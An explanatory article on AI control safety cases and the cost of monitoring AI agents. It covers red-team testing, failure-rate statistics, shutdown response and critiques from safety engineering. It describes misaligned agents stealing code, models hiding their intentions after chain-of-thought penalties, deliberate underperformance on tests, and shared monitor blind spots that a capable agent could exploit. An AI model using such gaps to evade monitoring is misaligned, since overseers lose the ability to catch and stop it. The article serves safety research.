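# Control safety cases and the cost of monitoring AI systems

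## What is a control safety case, and what is the control tax?

A control safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use because monitoring and other safeguards would stop it from causing serious harm, even if it tried to. The control tax is the computing, staff time and engineering those safeguards require, plus the delay and lost usefulness they cause. Both ideas belong to AI control, a line of AI safety research on how a company can get real work from a capable model when it cannot verify what the model is inclined to do.

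Most of the systems at issue are AI agents, which are language models with software tools attached. A language model alone only produces text, but the tools let an agent run code, edit files or send messages, and it can carry out a long task in many steps without a person approving each one. Every step uses inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. A monitor is a system that examines an agent's actions, reasoning or internal activity for signs of harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple arrangement in which a "watchdog" model checks the agent's inputs and outputs. The watchdog also needs inference, and much of the cost of monitoring comes from running it.

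A model is misaligned when its goals conflict with those that its developer and users intended. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of goals that involve subverting human oversight and gaining power, and notes that researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such goals. A control safety case does not need to settle that disagreement, because its argument has to hold whether or not the model is misaligned.

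### The parts of a safety case

Control safety cases take their form from a much older engineering practice. *Safety cases at AISI*, a statement of plans from the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

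*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. It defines evidence as an artefact, such as a test result or simulation data, that establishes facts a reader can trust, and an argument as the rule that links the evidence to the claim. The paper's aviation example begins with the claim that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe. Engineers split this into smaller claims about components, processes and operating conditions, and support these with design checks, records of how much of the system the tests covered, and formal proofs. The operating conditions supply the context, which matters because good results for one type of aircraft do not carry over to another.

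The argument connecting evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) faults one AI safety case template for this omission. The template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence is enough to establish that claim.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains two conventions that separate a safety case from an ordinary test report. First, the claim must concern an outcome. Following a standard or running the best available tests may count as evidence of safety, but not as a claim of safety. Second, the developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. In the paper's illustrative case, the developer must show that the yearly probability of the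 system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

The first formal safety cases in the UK date from 1965 and come from the nuclear industry, according to Feakins and colleagues. Before then, and long afterwards in many industries, companies assured safety by following specific product design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a firm could obey every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. Buhl and colleagues (2024) trace the spread of safety cases from energy, petrochemicals and transport to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators must approve a company's safety case before licensing the company to build or operate the facility.

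Despite the long use of safety cases, the same 2024 paper reports little empirical evidence that they work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics have argued for years that a poor safety case gives false assurance and that safety cases are very hard to review well.

Researchers began applying the idea to advanced AI in 2024. Clymer and his co-authors published their framework in March, and the paper by Buhl and her co-authors, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, followed in October. That year the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, also made safety cases a research programme. Its staff did not believe that anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. They instead proposed "sketches", which are detailed outlines of the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need, with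 guesses in place of missing results. In a later piece from the institute, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also concede that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI remain out of reach.

Part of the difficulty is that AI models are less predictable than an aircraft control system, which gives the same output for the same input and whose safety case stays largely stable until the next design change. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover an AI model's capabilities only after training it, and that an outside supplier may update a model without telling the organisation that uses it. Evidence about an earlier version may then be of little use in assessing the current one.

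AI researchers have also narrowed the scope of the safety case. In the older industries, engineers begin it at the design stage and maintain it until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI literature for concentrating on the single decision of whether to deploy an existing model. The control safety case has this narrower scope, since it concerns a finished model and the safeguards that a company places around it.

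### Three grounds for calling a deployment safe

Suppose a company gives an agent access to the code its own engineers rely on, and fears that the agent might plant a serious flaw there. The company could defend the deployment on three grounds. The agent may not be skilled enough to plant such a flaw, even with nobody watching (inability). It may have the skill, but monitors and human reviewers would catch the flaw before the code went into use (control). Or it may be able to plant the flaw undetected, but would not try (alignment, which Clymer and colleagues call trustworthiness). They add a fourth ground, deference, for a more distant future in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust.

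Each ground calls for different evidence. To show inability, a red team (people or models assigned to make a safety measure fail in a test) works out how the model could cause the harm. It then designs tasks the model would have to master first, and shows that the model fails them even after extra training. The conclusion has to hold in any realistic setting, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

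To test control, the red team attacks with the safeguards switched on, looking for the best strategy a hostile model could follow. From the start, the developer must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards. A safety case based on alignment demands the most, because the developer has to predict how the model will behave in situations that no one has tested.

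Inability was the natural first argument for safety. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities required for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to rule those risks out. But useful and dangerous skills overlap. An agent that can find obscure flaws in a large body of code has most of the skills it needs to exploit them. Clymer and colleagues argue that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities that developers test for, such as copying itself across the internet at a profit.

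Inability arguments are also weak because outside programmers can make a model more capable after testing by building software around it, known as scaffolding. A developer therefore needs a margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous, and every gain in capability shrinks that margin. These were forecasts in 2024, based more on reasoning about what skills have in common than on measurement. But it is hard to dispute that inability arguments will weaken if models keep improving.

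Clymer and his co-authors expect that strong alignment arguments for advanced systems will need fundamental research advances, whereas effective control measures probably will not. Buhl and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that arguments from observed behaviour are open to doubt, because a model that recognises a test may behave well in order to pass it. Control avoids some of this difficulty because the red team looks for what a hostile model could do instead of trusting the model's good conduct.

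A control safety case still contains a small alignment claim if the watchdog is an AI model, because someone has to show that the watchdog will do its job. Clymer and colleagues say this requires a trustworthiness argument about the watchdog. But the claim can concern a weaker model, which is easier to trust than the agent itself. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness as AI grows more powerful. A single safety case can combine several of these grounds.

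### The 2025 sketch

In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer, Benjamin Hilton, Buck Shlegeris and Geoffrey Irving set out the control argument in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, using the hypothetical case of an agent deployed inside an AI company. The paper was a joint work of the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, which specialises in AI control. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) summarises the paper's aim as outlining how control arguments could support a safety case for deployment.

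In their 2025 paper on debate, Buhl and colleagues place the sketch second in a series, after a sketch of an inability argument and before their own sketch on alignment. It has the status of a research proposal. Feakins and colleagues, who include it in their survey of the field, found that none of the work they cited on AI safety cases of this kind had gone through formal peer review.

### The control tax

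The term "control tax" also dates from 2025. Terekhov and colleagues introduced it in a paper that linked a monitor's accuracy to the degree of safety it can assure, and estimated what monitoring costs when the budget for checking is limited. Lim defines the tax as the operational and financial cost of building control measures into an AI system. The full tax has five components.

Computing is the easiest component to see, because a monitor that reads everything an agent writes uses computing power on all of it. Checks cause delay whenever an action must wait for them to finish. Staff spend time mainly on the cases that monitors flag. In one common arrangement, a weaker model that the company trusts scores each output for suspicion, and people audit the highest-scoring share. Engineers have to build and maintain the logs, the monitors and the gateway through which the agent's actions pass.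 The last component, lost usefulness, is the hardest to count. If a company withholds a tool from an agent because it cannot monitor the tool's use, it loses the work that the agent might have done with it, and that loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

These components assume a company that can install whatever safeguards it likes. Many organisations rent a model from a supplier and cannot inspect its internal activity or control when it changes. Lim proposes to split their control tax in two:

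realised control tax = instrumented-control cost + sovereignty discount cost

The first term is what the safeguards cost someone with full access. The second is the extra money, delay, remaining risk or lost usefulness from working around missing access, for instance by buying audit rights over a model that the customer cannot examine. Lim offers the formula as a research construct and warns that it does not work as an accounting identity, because some kinds of access cannot be bought.

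Cost matters to the argument itself because a control safety case depends on the safeguards in operation. If a company switches off its monitors, a control argument fails whatever the earlier tests showed, while a sound inability argument still holds. A company might also test its agent with a monitor that reads every action and later, to save money, have the monitor read one action in ten. Its test results would then no longer apply to the system in use. Slow monitoring can weaken the case too. Lim observes that if a monitor flags a dangerous action only after the agent has carried it out, the company can audit the action but not prevent it.

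British safety regulation already requires risk owners to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which Feakins and colleagues explain as a duty to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. To apply that test to an AI agent, a company would have to know what each additional safeguard costs and how much risk it removes.

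## How does the argument get from test results to a safe deployment?

To learn how much risk its safeguards remove, a company has to attack them and count how often the attacks succeed. That count comes from a limited test in an artificial setting, but the safety case has to cover months of real work. Most of the argument concerns what the test results imply about that work.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, describe the 2025 sketch's test procedure as five phases. The company specifies its control measures and builds a test environment that stands in for the real one. A red team then prepares a substitute for the agent, typically a model trained to attack, and runs it against the safeguards. Finally, the company extrapolates from the results to the deployment. Dassanayake and her co-authors apply the procedure to agents that manipulate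 a company's employees, but the reasoning is the same for other kinds of harm. It comes down to two inequalities:

real risk ≤ measured risk ≤ tolerated risk

The test shows directly whether the measured risk is within the tolerated risk. To show that the real risk is no higher than the measured risk, the company has to defend three claims: the test drew out the model's full ability to cause harm, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and extending the results to the larger deployment does not understate the risk.

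### Outcome, setting and tolerated risk

Before any testing, the company names the outcome it wants to prevent. In the sketch's scenario, an AI company has an agent run research experiments that involve confidential code. The agent can read and change files in the company's code repository and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The outcome to prevent is the agent sending the code outside the company. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) re-examines this scenario with a method that engineers use in aviation and other high-hazard industries, and lists other losses the deployment could cause, including legal violations and damage to the internal network. A safety case about stolen code gives no assurance about those losses, so a company that wants to prevent them too needs a broader claim or additional safety cases.

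The description of the setting has to be precise enough that a reader can tell when the setting has changed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The model version, scaffold and permissions define the agent's configuration, and the safety claim covers every configuration in use during a three-month window. After any change to the configuration, the agent cannot merge code into the company's software until the new configuration passes validation.

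Published safety cases can be much vaguer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for not defining "internal deployment" precisely. The term could cover all of Google, where the model might interact with systems that serve billions of people, or only the AI laboratory, where far fewer people would be directly exposed. This affects how strong the evidence must be, because the review ties the rigour of a safety case to the severity of the possible harm, the number of people and systems exposed, and the chance of controlling the harm once it has begun.

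The company must also say how much risk it will accept. It can choose an absolute figure, such as the yearly limit in the example by Buhl and colleagues. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a relative standard, under which internal use should not pose meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already do. The company then doesn't have to prove that the risk is zero. But a comparison gives little reassurance if the baseline's own safety is uncertain, and Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems are judged against people or software that nobody formally certified. An absolute figure also suits a control argument better, because the company can compare it with the rate that a red-team test produces.

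### The test must draw out the model's full ability

If the red team attacks less skilfully than the real model could, it will succeed too rarely and the measured risk will be too low. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore require a substitute that can carry out harmful plans at least as competently as the model it stands in for. They suggest giving the red team an advantage, such as information about the safeguards, and documenting how thoroughly it searched for weaknesses.

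A red team's failure to defeat safeguards is weak evidence that they work unless the same team would probably have defeated poor ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about tests of the models themselves. Suppose a test campaign finds harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one (90% against 10%). If the campaign instead finds harmful behaviour in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing is only one and a half times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one (15% against 10%).

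Measuring the detection rate requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. A company could check a control test the same way, by planting a known weakness in a copy of its safeguards and seeing whether the red team finds it.

The claim fails if a second team, with more time or better tools, succeeds where the first did not. Evidence that the model deliberately underperforms when it recognises that it is being tested would also undermine the claim, because the company could no longer tell how capable the substitute had to be.

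Even a sound claim holds only for a limited time. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues leaves a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. Dassanayake and colleagues expect the claim to become hard to justify when models are about as capable as human experts. At that point, a red team's failure to find a successful attack would no longer be good evidence that the model could not find one.

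### The safeguards must work as well in real use

A company can support the inference from test results to safe deployment by making the test harder for the safeguards than real use would be. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest either leaving some of the real system's safeguards out of the test or giving the agent's stand-in tools and access that the real agent would lack. If the safeguards hold under those conditions, the full set should do at least as well against the real agent, which has fewer ways to cause harm.

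People are part of the safeguards too, and they may behave differently in a test. A reviewer who knows that a red team is at work will probably read more carefully than usual. Dassanayake and colleagues propose manipulation tests in which the participants must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. The company must also show that knowing the study's purpose did not greatly affect the participants' responses.

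Testing can continue after launch. The scenario that Mylius analysed includes scheduled evaluations of the monitors and the human auditor, for instance with synthetic attacks. These evaluations would give the company current evidence about its safeguards and might reveal a decline before a real attack did.

The claim fails if the tested system differs from the live one, which can easily happen. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, observe that an AI company's internal systems change continuously as staff fine-tune models, build them into new workflows and give them different tools and permissions. A copy made for outside testers can become outdated, and the testers may find it hard to verify that it matches the original. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, found a flaw in Anthropic's live monitoring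 that would have been hard to notice without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators employee-like access to internal systems so that they can test the safeguards actually in use.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns deployments of several interacting agents, calls for a new certification after any change to the model, its prompt, its resources or the rules of the deployment. It also warns that a company can reuse the test procedure in another deployment but not the numbers, so it has to run the test again there. Recertification is demanding for a company that updates its agents often, because after every update it would have to repeat the red-team test or at least explain why the old results still applied.

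### The results must extend to a larger deployment

A deployment may involve far more tasks than any test. Suppose a red team runs n independent trials and the safeguards stop every attack. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and Kaur traces its formal statement to 1983.

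For example, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Multiplying this rate by the number of tasks in a deployment gives the number of failures it would produce, which is 1,000 for a million tasks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication as a first-order estimate, assuming that the events are independent and the conditions fixed.

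The true rate might be much lower, or even zero, but a test of this size cannot show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure in a million tasks, the red team would need three million trials without a failure, three times the size of the deployment. Passing a smaller test is weaker evidence than it seems. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass a test of 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time.

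The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. If an expert makes a hundred attempts and adapts each one to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are not independent. Results on similar tasks are also correlated, though less strongly. Suppose the 3,000 tasks come in groups of 25 variations on a theme, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent trials. The upper bound rises to roughly 0.34%, or 3,400 failures in a million tasks. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation statistically to get an exact bound.

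The test tasks must also resemble the real ones. Without some assumption linking the two, zero failures on the test tasks places no limit on the failure rate for real tasks. Kaur compared two public collections of adversarial prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The adversarial prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so it does not show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. A company testing an internal agent is in a better position because it can draw its test tasks from records of its engineers' work.

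Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a more flexible calculation. They assume that a developer can fix or plan for failures it has already seen, such as an agent deleting an important database, and after every trial they calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid even if the developer keeps checking it and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. Stopping this way would invalidate a limit calculated for a fixed number of trials. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter limits than the standard estimator with a simple correction for repeated checking.

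An extension of the method covers known differences between the test tasks and the real ones. The method still assumes that the real tasks come from a fixed distribution, so a change in how staff use the agent would undermine the result. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way after testing as during it, which can't be taken for granted in a control argument.

Dassanayake and her co-authors suggest a safety margin large enough to keep the total risk over the deployment acceptable even if the tasks change. A company could further support the claim that the risk is acceptable by limiting the period and the number of tasks that its safety case covers. That claim fails if the agent's workload exceeds either limit, or if staff start giving it kinds of work that the test didn't include.

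### The value of catching an attempt

The figure of 1,000 failures applies if the agent attacks on every task, as in the test. A real agent might attack rarely or never, but a control safety case cannot rely on that. However, an agent that attacks on every task also gives the monitors a million chances to catch it, which the rule of three doesn't account for.

Suppose each attempt has one of three results. It succeeds with probability s, the safeguards catch it with probability c, or it fails without anyone noticing and the agent can try again. The company ends the deployment at the first catch. Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so the chance of a success before any catch is the sum of the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second, and so on:

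s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s/(s + c)

Suppose each attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the upper bound from the 3,000 trials, and a 20% chance of being caught. The chance that an attack succeeds before any is caught is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%. It stays at about 0.5% however large the deployment is, because an agent that keeps attacking will make only about five attempts on average before one succeeds or is caught.

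The company can estimate both the catch rate and the success rate from the same 3,000 trials. If the safeguards caught 600 attempts and none succeeded, the 95% range for the catch rate would run from about 18.6% to 21.4%. Even at the lower end, the answer would still be close to 0.5%. The company can therefore measure the catch rate fairly precisely, and most of the uncertainty is in the success rate.

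The safeguards in this example miss almost four in five attempts. The overall chance of a success is still low because very few attempts would work, either because other restrictions block them or because the harm is difficult to cause. Doubling the catch rate to 40% would halve the overall chance to about 0.25%, and halving the share of attempts that succeed would have almost the same effect.

Whether 0.5% is acceptable depends on the outcome. A company might accept it if the outcome were the theft of a minor piece of code. For a disaster that kills 1,000 or more people, the limit in the example by Buhl and colleagues is one in ten million per year. If the deployment lasted a year and the catch rate stayed at 20%, the success rate would have to be about one in 50 million. To show this, the red team would need about 150 million trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

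The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chances each time. Monitors can catch nothing on one type of task even when their average catch rate is above zero. For that type, c is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance of eventual success. A cautious company would therefore use the lowest catch rate its red team found on any type of task.

Attempts are not independent either if the agent can learn from its failures. In the scenario Mylius analysed, software resets the agent's memory between tasks, and a faulty reset is one way the safeguards could fail.

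The safeguards must also remain unchanged. If an update to the agent raised its success rate from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that it succeeds before it is first caught would rise from 0.5% to almost 5%. The company might not notice, because the catch rate could stay the same.

### The response to an alert

The formula also assumes that the first catch really stops the agent. In practice an alert reaches a person or a program, which may dismiss it as a false alarm or merely block the one action. Let r be the share of catches that end the deployment. The chance of a success before the end becomes s/(s + rc). With the same illustrative rates as before, it rises as follows:

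| Share of catches that end the deployment | Chance of a success before the deployment ends |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0% | 63% after 1,000 attempts, and almost certain after 10,000 |

In the last row, the catches don't reduce the number of failures, so over a million attempts the company has the same 1,000 failures as in the first calculation.

A slow response has a similar effect. The time between a harmful action and the moment someone or something stops the activity is known as the exposure window, and a later section gives measured alert times. If an agent can make d more attempts between the first catch and the shutdown, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

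1 − [c/(s + c)] × (1 − s)ᵈ

With the same rates, ten further attempts raise the chance from 0.5% to about 1.5%, a hundred raise it to about 10%, and a thousand raise it to about 63%. A company that runs many copies of an agent could quickly reach that many attempts unless the shutdown covers every copy.

Restarting the agent also weakens the result. Suppose the company stops it after each catch, finds no clear evidence of hostility and switches the same model back on. Each restart adds another 0.5% chance that the agent succeeds before it is next caught. After a hundred such rounds, the chance of at least one success is about 39%. A shutdown therefore protects the company only if it lasts until the company has changed the model or the safeguards enough to justify a new safety case.

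Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, concludes more generally that a completed test cannot by itself limit the harm that follows, but continued monitoring with permanent withdrawal of permission can limit the total harm.

Ending a deployment is partly a management decision. Mylius examines how that decision could go wrong in the sketch's scenario. The team in charge might fail to shut the agent down after a theft, shut it down when no theft had occurred, act too late, or keep it off longer than necessary. In one example, the team detects an attempted theft but lets the agent finish an important research task under closer monitoring, and the theft succeeds. Mylius attributes the delay to commercial pressure, an underestimate of the possible damage, and security staff who lack the authority to overrule the research managers.

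Red-team trials that end when a monitor raises an alert do not test any of this. To justify the assumption that a catch ends the deployment, the safety case would need to state who can stop the agent without further approval and which alerts require them to do so. It would also need results from unannounced drills that show how often staff stopped every copy of the agent and how many more actions those copies completed first. The company could then put its own values for r and d into the formulas.

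## What are the strongest objections to the argument?

A company could measure every number in these formulas with red-team tests and drills and still have a poor safety case. Safety engineers object to the way AI researchers build the whole argument. Other critics doubt that a developer can judge its own evidence fairly, or that any test can simulate a model more skilled than the testers.

### Departures from safety engineering

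Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. The early AI papers justify safety cases by citing their long use in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. That history is no reason to trust an AI safety case made without the techniques those industries use.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases concentrate on the deployment decision, when a developer can call a finished model safe simply because it found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird hits the propeller is one step among many. They therefore also want evidence about the training data, the training methods and management's decision to pursue a new design. They reject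 a suggestion by Benjamin Hilton and his co-authors that arguments from an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think a more capable and more opaque system probably depends more on the organisation around it.

Safety engineers begin by listing hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. AI papers often consider only catastrophes, which Clymer and his co-authors define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Engineers would treat a badly specified goal as a hazard wherever it appeared. Feakins and colleagues ask whether such a goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that threshold, and who decides. They also object to a proposal that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany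 them.

The proposed alternative starts with risk assessment. The developer tries to eliminate each hazard, reduces the likelihood or severity of those it cannot eliminate, and tracks them all in a hazard log. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For example, a developer cannot remove everything about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data, but it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add another safeguard for requests that still get through, and record the remaining risk.

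The paper also contains a worked argument in goal structuring notation, a diagram format common in military aviation. Its top-level goal is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. Below this are two hazardous events, weapons assistance and deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developer's goals), with evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. That evidence comes from published research on various models, so the example shows how to lay out a through-life argument, but not that one would succeed for any particular system.

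Buhl and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper before this critique appeared, but they answer part of it. They point out that opaque inner workings and open-ended uses make it hard to predict whether and how a frontier model will cause harm. A hazard list drawn up before training would therefore have large gaps. They value safety cases partly because the format can accommodate changing capabilities and safeguards. They also concede a good deal by claiming only that rudimentary safety cases are feasible now and by calling for research on how developers should update a case after deployment.

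There is also a principled reason to leave a model's training out of a control safety case. The argument assumes a hostile model, so careful training cannot count as evidence that the model will behave well. But training also affects how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the model learned to hide its intentions. A company that began its safety case only after such training would learn too late that it had damaged one of its safeguards. The engineers' criticism therefore seems right on this point, even for control.

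The RobotCorp example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests that a control argument can meet many of their standards. The paper's writers include Robin Bloomfield, an assurance specialist at City St George's, University of London. They set the threshold for unacceptable harm far below catastrophe, at a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They allow a one in 10,000 probability of such harm over three months. They assign half of that to human malice and split the rest equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming (covert pursuit of goals the company did not intend), which leaves one in 40,000 for each.

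These allocations add up only if every scenario belongs to exactly one branch, and the writers have not yet tested that rule on mixed cases. They also have not derived the one-in-10,000 target or gathered the evidence for their code checks. The example shows that control arguments fit an established assurance format, but it is still unknown whether a company could supply the evidence.

### The search for confirming evidence

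A developer that writes its own safety case usually wants the case to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats writing such a case as an example of motivated reasoning. Even honest staff who expect a model to be harmless may test its hacking skills on tasks that are unlikely to reveal them. In a control test, they might choose tasks on which the monitors do well, or stop looking for attack strategies after the first few fail.

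Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But they share his worry about "paper safety", the engineers' term for documents that only rubber-stamp a decision.

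One remedy is a systematic search for defeaters, which are facts or doubts that would undermine a step in the argument. People are poor at finding defeaters in their own arguments, so the usual reply to this objection is independent review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports one such review of a published case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it.

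DeepMind assumed in its case that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers countered with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A control safety case could have the same gap, because a monitor trained to look for concealment might miss harm done openly through a trusted update channel.

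The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. They did not see its hazard analysis and had to supply their own definition of severe harm. Closer access is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system*, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research in July and August 2026 exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

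Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* argues that companies will increasingly need outsiders to hold them accountable for the adequacy of their evidence about risk. But the DeepMind review took four person-months for a single round of comments. RobotCorp's safety claim lasts only three months, so a review on the same schedule would finish as the claim expired. A company could have outsiders examine the whole argument once and then only the changes after each update, but someone would still have to judge which changes mattered.

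Independent review also does little good if the decision-maker does not understand the safety case. The RobotCorp team drafted tests for the decision-maker as well. In one, someone plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision-maker to find it. The team has not yet run these tests.

### A red team weaker than the model

Even an independent and determined red team may be less capable than the model. The 3,000 failed attempts in the earlier example put an upper bound on that team's success rate, but not on the success rate of an attacker who knows a technique the team has never thought of.

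Developers make this problem worse as they improve their products. The DeepMind reviewers observe that situational awareness (a model's understanding of what it is and how people oversee it) and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful. Companies are therefore working to strengthen abilities that could invalidate their safety cases. The reviewers recommend that developers state in advance which observed behaviour would invalidate a safety case.

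An argument that will expire can still be sound until then. RobotCorp's rule that a changed agent may only propose code until it passes validation covers updates the company knows about. The rule helps less if the model was already more capable than the red team at the last validation.

The RobotCorp case therefore does not rely on any reviewer being able to outsmart the agent. It assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and the review rules, and can spread an attack over any number of code changes. Every change, not just a sample, must pass checks that run on systems the agent cannot alter and use tools with different weaknesses. Another analysis examines all of the agent's changes together, in case the agent is assembling an attack from harmless-looking pieces. If bad code still gets through, physical limits on the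 robots restrict the harm it can do.

The physical limits are the most convincing part of this reply, because better code cannot override them. However, many deployments have no comparable limits. Cutting off an agent's outside connections would make it much harder for the agent to steal confidential code, but the research agent in the 2025 control sketch needs the web.

RobotCorp still needs to measure how often its code checks detect harmful changes. It plans to plant such changes and count how many the checks catch. If the people or models writing them are less capable than the assumed adversary, the measured rate will be too high and the original objection still applies. The analysis of changes over time has no established precedent, so the company cannot compare its performance with past practice.

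Reading a model's reasoning might let a weaker overseer check a stronger agent. OpenAI noted in 2025 that a person cannot realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. But its reasoning models often wrote plainly in their chains of thought that they intended to cheat, and another model could flag this. OpenAI suggested that such monitoring might be one of the few tools available for overseeing superhuman models, but it works only while models keep writing down their intentions.

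### Shared causes of failure

A company that does not trust any single safeguard can use several. Suppose two layers of monitoring each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, both will miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. Without that assumption, the calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The result depends heavily on the last term:

| Chance that the second layer misses an attack the first has missed | Attacks that get past both layers |
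|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (the same blind spots) | 10% |

Each layer misses 10% of all attacks in every row, so testing the layers separately would not reveal which row applies.

Even an uncommon shared weakness can dominate the total. Suppose 5% of attacks use a technique that neither layer can recognise, and the layers fail independently on the rest. To miss 10% overall, each layer must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past both is then:

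0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

Together, the two layers would miss 5.3% of attacks, more than five times the figure for independent layers. A third layer with the same weakness would lower this only to about 5.0%, whereas multiplying the three miss rates would give 0.1%. The company would pay for another monitor and gain very little. The 5.3% also assumes a fixed mix of attacks. An agent that discovered the shared weakness could use it every time, and every attack would then get past both layers.

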